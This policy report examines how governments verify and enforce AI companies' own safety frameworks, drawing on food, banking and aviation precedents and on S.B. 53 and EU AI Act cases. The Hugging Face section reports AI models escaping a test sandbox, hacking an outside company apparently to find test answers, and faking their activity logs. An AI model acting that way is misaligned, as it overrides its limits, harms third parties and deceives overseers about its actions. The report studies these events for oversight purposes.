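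Evaluators that are independent of AI companies may still be distrusted. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much research on AI risk. An evaluator that takes no money from the companies needs another source of funding, and a government that distrusts the donors may reject the evaluator's findings.

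### Licensed private verifiers

Governments can also license private regulators to oversee AI companies. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, proposed such a system, which they called "regulatory markets." A government would set the outcomes it wanted and require each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes, and could pay for expertise that a government agency cannot afford.

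By June 2026 Virginia and Connecticut had passed laws that provide for independent verification organizations, and California followed in September. In California, A.B. 1405 requires everyone who audits AI controls for compliance with state law to register, and S.B. 813 creates an optional state credential for verifiers that can show expertise in AI risk. An order from Governor Newsom moved the registry's deadline from 2029 to 2027.

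The registration law has strict independence rules, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not have financial or business interests that would impair their objectivity, or review their own earlier work. Nobody who was responsible for the matter being audited at the company in the previous 12 months may work on the audit. Each report must cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, which nobody at OpenAI will be checking.

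However, neither law requires a company to get an audit, whereas Illinois will from 2028. The incentive to get one is legal protection. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

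The main objection to private verifiers is that companies will hire the most lenient ones, so verifiers may compete to please the companies they judge. The standard example is credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers of the securities they rate. The U.S. commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

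Thomas adds the practical objection that regulatory markets duplicate work, because the government has to develop and run its own tests to learn whether a verifier's results are valid. The duplication is probably worthwhile, since spot checks cost less than testing everything.

The best-known remedy is to assign verifiers at random, as Anthropic has proposed for high-stakes cases. Good evidence for a similar approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and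 had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment combined random assignment with a central fund and repeat measurements, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without them. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for smoke than for an AI company's internal controls. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and OpenAI found only four partners for its first round. A government could start with a central fund and repeat checks, which work even with few auditors.

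Paying auditors for each problem they find can backfire, as Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han showed in a mathematical model of AI auditing. If companies behave well whenever they expect a good auditor, good auditors find few problems and earn little, so few people invest in becoming one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend rewarding auditors for developing better methods, whether or not they catch anyone.

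Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities. Congress reduced this to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

### Food safety plans

Food regulators have the longest experience of turning a company's safety method into law. Around 1960, the American food company Pillsbury began working with NASA and a U.S. Army laboratory on food for astronauts. They would have had to destroy most of a batch to prove it safe by testing the finished product, so Howard Bauman's team at Pillsbury looked for the steps in production where something could go wrong. The method became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP.

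Under HACCP, a food plant lists the hazards in its process and finds the steps, such as cooking, where it can control them. For each step it sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, then monitors it, corrects failures, checks that the system works and keeps records. The company writes the plan, much as a frontier developer writes its safety framework.

In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. Three years later the U.S. Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to have HACCP plans, but it also kept its inspectors in the plants, set limits on how often raw products could test positive for Salmonella, and took the samples itself.

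The share of ground beef samples containing Salmonella fell from 7.5% before the rule to 1.1% by 2005. For chicken, the rate fell from 20% before the rule to 11.5% in 2002, but rose to 16.3% in 2005. The department saw the increase because it measured the rate itself. In early 2006 it announced more frequent tests for plants with poor results, and the rate fell to 11.4% that year.

HACCP was not the only reason beef became cleaner, because the department had separately banned a dangerous strain of E. coli from ground beef in 1994. Americans' infections with that strain were 44% lower in 2010 than in 1996–1998, while Salmonella infections had not fallen. The department also had less power than it had thought. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not close a Texas beef plant, Supreme Beef, merely for failing Salmonella tests. A legislature that lets companies write their own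 plans should therefore state in the law what happens when the results are bad.

### Banks' own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that losses do not ruin them. Under the international Basel II agreement of 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The basic rule was:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

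A bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. If its own model produced a weight of 40%, it needed only €3.2 million. The bank could lend out the difference or pay it to shareholders, so it had a strong reason to prefer a model that produced low risk estimates.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German loans by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that banks systematically underreported risk after the change, and that those with the most to gain underreported more. The Basel Committee, the group of banking supervisors that wrote the agreement, compared major banks in 2013 and found that up to three-quarters of the differences in their risk weights reflected real differences in risk. The rest came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices, which could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage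 points in either direction for some outlying banks.

Supervisors already had a better check for banks' trading losses. Since the 1990s they had compared each model's daily forecasts with the bank's results over about 250 trading days, and raised the capital requirement if losses exceeded the forecast more than four times. This check is harder to apply to loans, which may take years to default, or to crises, which may come once in a generation. Even for trading, it failed to prepare banks for 2008, because the models were based on data from calm markets.

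In 2017 the Basel Committee decided that a bank's total risk-weighted assets, as calculated with its own models, could no longer fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If a bank held nothing but loans like the one above, it would now need at least €5.8 million of capital for each (8% × 72.5% × €100 million), whatever its model estimated. The committee also banned internal models for shares and restricted them for loans to large companies and other banks, where defaults are too rare to estimate reliably.

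### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and for decades flying became safer under that system. Under a newer version that began in 2009, Boeing managed its own unit of about 1,500 people who acted for the agency, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, up from 28 of 87 at the start, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

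The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down by moving part of the tail. An early version could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA engineers did not know about the change. The software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States.

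Boeing had a financial reason to make the new aircraft look familiar, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

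Congress had expanded delegation in October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash. It reversed course in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with their work.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | What companies decided | What the government could measure itself | Result |
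|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety plans | Hazards, limits and monitoring | Salmonella in samples it took | Much cleaner beef, mixed results for chicken |
| Banks' risk models | How risky their loans were | Trading losses daily, loan defaults only slowly | Underreported risk, then a floor |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Most certification work | Little without Boeing's information | 346 deaths, then tighter control |

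The companies had the expertise in all three cases, so expertise does not explain the difference. The food regulator could measure the outcome often, without asking the company's permission or trusting its paperwork. Bank supervisors could do this for trading but not for most loans, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. A bank gained immediately from a low estimate of risk, and Boeing gained from avoiding simulator training. Meat companies also wanted to save money, but laboratory tests revealed their failures within weeks.

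The food and banking rules also set a minimum that companies could not argue down, though banks got a permanent one only after the crisis. Regulators cannot set such a minimum for everything in AI. A catastrophe caused by a model is more like a banking crisis than a case of contaminated meat, because nobody can wait for enough of them to test a forecast.

Other parts of AI safety are more like Salmonella testing. A government laboratory could regularly attack a model's safeguards, or plant sabotage attempts and count how many the company's monitors catch. It could publish the results and leave the design of the safeguards to the company. The existing U.S. testing agreements don't go this far because they depend on the companies' consent.

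The Accord lets companies choose the outcome measure, the minimum standard and the auditor. It gives their boards more information about safety than most had before, and an auditor with good access may find serious problems. But the Accord gives no agency the job of looking for them, and even the FAA, which had legal authority over Boeing and an office devoted to overseeing it, missed a change in one piece of software.

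## Enforcing and updating a rule built on company practice

When a law makes a company's safety framework binding, the regulator has to judge the company against text the company wrote. Companies also keep changing the practices behind that text, as four leading developers did when they softened their promises to pause. California ran into both problems within six weeks of S.B. 53 taking effect.

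### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. At that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53, saying that the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

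OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that a High rating triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card released with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it could not measure this definitively and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for working autonomously. Calvin, of Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

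A regulator who took up the complaint would have to decide what the sentence meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote the sentence and ran the tests. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but S.B. 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Its ban on false statements also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

In the system card, OpenAI said it was only clarifying what it had always meant. If the regulator accepts that, a company can narrow a promise on the day it releases a model, without publishing the justification that S.B. 53 requires for a material change.

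The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or finding on the complaint appears to have become public since. In May OpenAI published the separate framework it uses to meet its legal duties, so a similar complaint today would have to start from that document.

### The Hugging Face hack and California's lawsuit

The hack of Hugging Face tested the law's reporting duty. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally make them refuse, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their isolated environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents joined the attack,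 and some faked parts of their activity logs.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under S.B. 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's rule on deceptive models excludes tests designed to elicit deception. Snow's office could perhaps have read that exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and the agents' faked logs were not part of that design. The office would still have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

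Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with S.B. 53. The outside investigators OpenAI let in could not determine that either. They had agreed to study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded.

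Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information and said he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, by his office's account, OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

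The suit reportedly alleges public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. News coverage of the complaint does not mention a claim under S.B. 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and made deceptive safety promises. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

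The older laws give Bonta remedies that S.B. 53 lacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from its practices and change them, including by adding monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. The court order matters much more than these penalties, which would total only $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. That is a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of S.B. 53.

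Almost a year after S.B. 53 took effect, California has one public complaint under it, with no known outcome, and one large lawsuit that apparently rests on other laws. The published frameworks may still help Bonta, because a company's written promises are natural evidence in a case about deceptive promises.

The state is also short of people who can check a company's claims. Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on carrying out S.B. 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies what they say. It concludes that California still needs a stronger group of evaluators and must make sure the government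 receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### The EU AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on August 2, 2026. By then it had tools for complaints and whistleblowers, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

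The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine per violation.

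In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins at other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The public record does not yet show any formal proceeding or fine against a model provider under these rules.

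The companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, and some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

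Both signed the code of practice, so the office can also ask whether they followed it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, the Future Society, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including how much computing power they used and how their models scored. Under the Act, the office can evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are insufficient.

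### New York before January 2027

New York has no enforcement record because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The final law puts large frontier developers under a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. These developers must register with the office, which can make rules and will report every year.

The department has experience examining companies' internal models and controls, but it has never examined an AI developer's tests. Its most urgent task is probably to decide what counts as a reportable incident. New York moved its text close to California's, so the office should tell companies before January whether it expects a report when a model escapes during a test. Otherwise each company will have to decide for itself within 72 hours.

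### Four ways to update the rule

If several large developers dropped the same safeguard, such as outside testing before release, none would violate S.B. 53 as long as each published a new framework with a justification.

California relies on a yearly Department of Technology report on the law's definitions. The law firm O'Melveny describes this requirement as a duty to keep the law current, but the report might not mention the missing safeguard if it covers only which models and companies fall under the law. If legislators waited for the January 2028 report and passed a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2029, 22 months after the companies acted. Legislators can move faster, as they did with S.B. 53, whose main duties took effect less than six months after Wiener added them to the bill.

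A new bill reopens the whole law to lobbying, and lobbying is how S.B. 53 lost its audits. Companies may also lobby for stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against S.B. 53, asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

In the EU, the AI Office can respond before anyone rewrites the code of practice. It receives companies' unredacted frameworks and could send questions within weeks. Four companies cannot lower the code's "state of the art" standard just by acting together, but the office has to be willing to make that argument. After the Hugging Face hack, the office took about three months to question OpenAI. If it opens a formal case, that will have taken at least five months.

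Rewriting the code would be slower. The AI Act requires the office to encourage reviews "as appropriate" but sets no deadline, and the first code took about a year from the call for participants to the final text. A review would bring companies back to the workshops, where they could again threaten not to sign. It would also invite pressure from Washington. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price," according to Soares.

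An agency with rulemaking power could require the missing safeguard directly if the statute lets it regulate safeguards and not just paperwork. New York agencies generally must allow 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, so a simple rule could take effect within several months. They can also adopt an emergency rule immediately, for up to 90 days at a time. Contested rules take far longer; the U.S. Department of Agriculture took three years after the Jack in the Box outbreak to require food safety plans. Companies can lobby the agency in private and sue over the result, but their written comments usually leave a better record than a late amendment to a bill.

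A legislature can also give a law an expiry date, so that legislators must vote again to keep it. This doesn't improve the safeguard before that date, and if legislators fail to agree, the law lapses, which favors those who want no rule. In 2025 a widely supported law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks because Congress didn't renew it in time. An expiry date works better on a concession. For example, if a law exempts companies from outside audits because auditors are scarce, the exemption could end after three years unless the companies persuade legislators to renew it.

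| Means of updating | Likely response if several companies drop a safeguard | Main opening for lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report to the legislature | Six months at best, almost two years if legislators wait for the report | The whole law is open to amendment |
| Review of the EU code | Questions within weeks, a new text in about a year | Companies help redraft the code and can refuse to sign |
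| Agency rulemaking | Immediate in an emergency, otherwise months to years | Comments, private meetings and lawsuits |
| Expiry date | None until the date arrives | Opponents only have to block renewal |

The AI Office's power to question a company is the best of these options for dealing with a sudden change, and a legislature could add something simpler. If S.B. 53 required companies to give 60 days' notice before weakening a promise, instead of explaining the change afterward, the regulator could object while the old promise still applied. Companies would reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes.

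### A checklist for the regulator

The regulator should make these requests routinely, since a company that is already under investigation has more reason to delay.

| Request | Compare with | Sign of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Every dated version of the legal and voluntary frameworks | The version in force at the last major release | "Will" becomes "may," or a promise moves from the legal document to the voluntary one |
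| Full test results, including discarded runs | The system card and the framework's thresholds | A test disappears, or a threshold rises as a model approaches it |
| The record of which safeguards the company chose for a release, and why | The framework as it stood before the release | A "clarification" appears on release day |
| A log of all incidents, including unreported ones | Monitoring alerts, staff complaints and accounts from victims | Outsiders know of incidents that the log omits |
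| Agreements with outside evaluators | What the evaluators asked to examine | The company puts its own response or its most capable models off limits |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | The computing power and permissions that internal models actually have | Internal use grows while the summary stays the same |

A rewritten framework can be long, and the company will usually describe the changes as improvements. Some changes are improvements, as when Anthropic replaced frequent tests with better ones. A regulator can check by applying the old and new texts to the same model. If the old text required a safeguard that the new one does not, the company has weakened its framework, and the regulator can ask what evidence justifies the change. GPT-5.3-Codex is such a case if the Midas Project read the old text correctly.

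The regulator should also compare when different companies change their practices. A single company that drops a test may have found a better one. If three companies drop the same test within a few months, the regulator should ask each for its internal reasons, and whether it was relying on a clause that lets it relax its own practices when a rival does.

Because documents will not reveal everything, the regulator should repeat a sample of the company's tests and interview the staff who ran them. Staff can also come forward, but the late amendments that Winshell describes give engineers outside the safety team less reason to report a disabled monitor, so the regulator may have to seek them out.

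## Testing whether the result is regulatory capture

People on opposite sides of the AI debate accuse each other of regulatory capture but mean different things by it. Some say Anthropic and OpenAI want strict rules to keep smaller rivals out. Others say the industry has made the rules so weak that they hardly matter. Researchers can check both accusations against the texts of the laws, but the answer depends partly on what counts as the public interest.

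### An outcome and a cause

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. A rule that serves the public is therefore not capture, even if companies persuaded the legislature to adopt it, and neither is a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry influence.

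Company influence on a rule isn't enough to show regulatory capture, because governments need the companies' knowledge. For example, the duty to publish a safety framework came from company practice, but independent experts wanted it too. A test that counted every accepted company suggestion as capture would wrongly include that duty.

A company's motives don't settle the question either. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their concern. Albergotti may well be right, but a company can obtain a good rule or one that harms the public whether or not it is sincere.

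The harder part is deciding what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness, fairness and legal certainty, and these goals can conflict. For example, California legislators removed outside audits from S.B. 53. Someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes will think the public lost something, but someone who cares most about helping new companies compete may think it gained, and would not see capture even if a lobbyist had drafted the deletion.

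One way to limit this disagreement is to judge a rule by the purpose its government announced, in the law or in the advice of experts it appointed. But companies may have helped choose that purpose. A law that covers only catastrophes can do well by this standard even if companies steered legislators away from addressing discrimination or surveillance.

### What the experts said in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewees looked at a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

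| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape research through funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts or release only the favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers |
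| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content, co-host events, befriend journalists |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time. The counts measure how many experts thought a mechanism mattered, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and colleagues' sample was also small and not random.

Agenda-setting matters most for rules built on company practice. Several interviewees worried that companies set the terms of regulation by publishing their own policies first, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful. A former congressional staffer explained that a large company might want its existing practices made into law because it would have to spend little more on compliance, while its competitors would have to catch up.

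Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues also warned against declaring it captured while debates were continuing. This was a reasonable finding in early 2024, but it is weak evidence about the present. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there were hardly any outcomes to judge.

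### Counting capture in the news

In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin read 100 news articles and found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. They first drew up a list of 27 patterns, in five categories, from academic literature and media reports, then marked each pattern in the articles by hand. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France.

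The two most common categories were influence over how people discuss and understand AI, and what the researchers call "elusion of law," which includes breaking antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The articles also often contained arguments justifying the companies' conduct, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

The researchers counted 249 mechanisms, not 249 captured policies. There were about two and a half mechanisms per article, and each meets at most one of the two conditions that Wei and colleagues set. A company that trains a model on pirated books, for example, may break copyright law without influencing any policymaker. The number also depends on what journalists chose to report, and they are more likely to write about lobbying than about an official who ignored it.

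The study does support the interviews on one point. Drawing on different evidence, both found that companies' influence over how people frame AI was among the most common mechanisms.

### Strict rules or weak ones

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Under this theory, established companies want strict rules to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in Townhall. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect established companies in this way, and that general law on fraud, contracts and injury can already deal with most new technologies.

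Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers had no market to protect because their products had not yet succeeded commercially, an argument that is weaker now. Another said that regulatory barriers matter little when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

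The two theories predict different laws, so a researcher can look at the final text and see which it resembles.

| | Strict rules to keep rivals out | Weak rules or none |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Leading developers in favor, smaller ones against | Leading developers or their trade groups against |
| Costs | High fixed costs, or permission needed to enter the market | Few duties and low fines |
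| Companies covered | Startups too | Only a few large companies |
| Changes during drafting | Stricter and broader | Looser and narrower |

Some people have reasons of their own to allege regulatory capture. Laura Adler, a sociologist, has shown how such allegations helped legitimize the deregulation of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing market. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture.

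### The dispute over pacing the frontier

The most public test of the charge that AI companies want strict rules came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing faster than companies could make it safe, and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

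Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised similar access, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

Sacks replied on September 13 in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that would override product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. Insisting on their preferred rules first, he wrote, would be "just another bid for regulatory capture."

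Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected the same day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the plan a cartel, because a few dominant companies would write the rules for everyone else. He compares it with the official status that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating firms in 1975. The commission published no criteria for how others could get that status, and 25 years later there were still only three. He also cites a European antitrust exemption from 1985. Car manufacturers had argued that cars were so complex and dangerous that they needed to control who sold and repaired them.

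*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The columnist points out that Stigler had answered this question half a century earlier by explaining that leaders seek rules that would bankrupt somebody else.

The companies defended themselves by pointing to their record. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had long advocated regulation, even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and a spokesperson repeated that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. This is some evidence of sincerity, but neither answer addresses the effect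 on competitors. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that no company backing the plan had named a future model that it would delay.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself. But it may lose customers to one that doesn't, and companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. Amodei's request for government help is therefore consistent with a real safety concern, though a company that wanted a cartel would ask for the same thing. We can distinguish the two motives by the terms of the limit, but not by the request alone.

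Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on an ability scale and a rival's scores 80. A ceiling of 110 would hold the leader back while the rival caught up. If each company could instead improve by at most 10% a year, the leader would reach 110 and the rival 88, widening the gap from 20 points to 22, so smaller companies would have reason to oppose this design. Amodei's phrase, limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress," could describe either one.

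Gomez's question about who writes the rules is the strongest part of the objection. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from CAISI. Stosz now works at Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI chose. But Gomez has an interest too. His company, Cohere, had the lowest-scoring safety framework of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, so almost any serious standard would cost Cohere more to meet than it would cost Anthropic.

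The plan has not yet produced a binding law, so there is no outcome that could count as capture. The Accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month includes outside evaluators, but it is voluntary and puts no duties on smaller rivals.

### What an audit costs a small company

The Townhall opinion piece makes the economic case against Amodei's plan. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot, while liability grows with the harm a company's product does. An incumbent would therefore prefer audits to liability.

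The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a law requires a yearly audit that costs $5 million whatever the size of the company.

| Yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Above S.B. 53's revenue threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | No |
| $100 million | 5% | No |
| $500 million | 1% | At the line; the law covers companies above it |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Yes |

Without a threshold, the audit could put the smallest company out of business but would barely affect the largest. This is the effect Stigler's theory describes, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

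S.B. 53's revenue threshold mostly prevents compliance costs from falling disproportionately on small companies. The law does not require audits, but if it required them only of large developers, an audit would cost no company more than 1% of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers have only basic duties. The threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting, which suggests the law was not designed to burden startups.

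Because of the threshold, a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $5 million for earning $2 million more. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duty. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a startup with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and stay exempt. Raising the threshold protects competition but exempts more models from the law's main duties.

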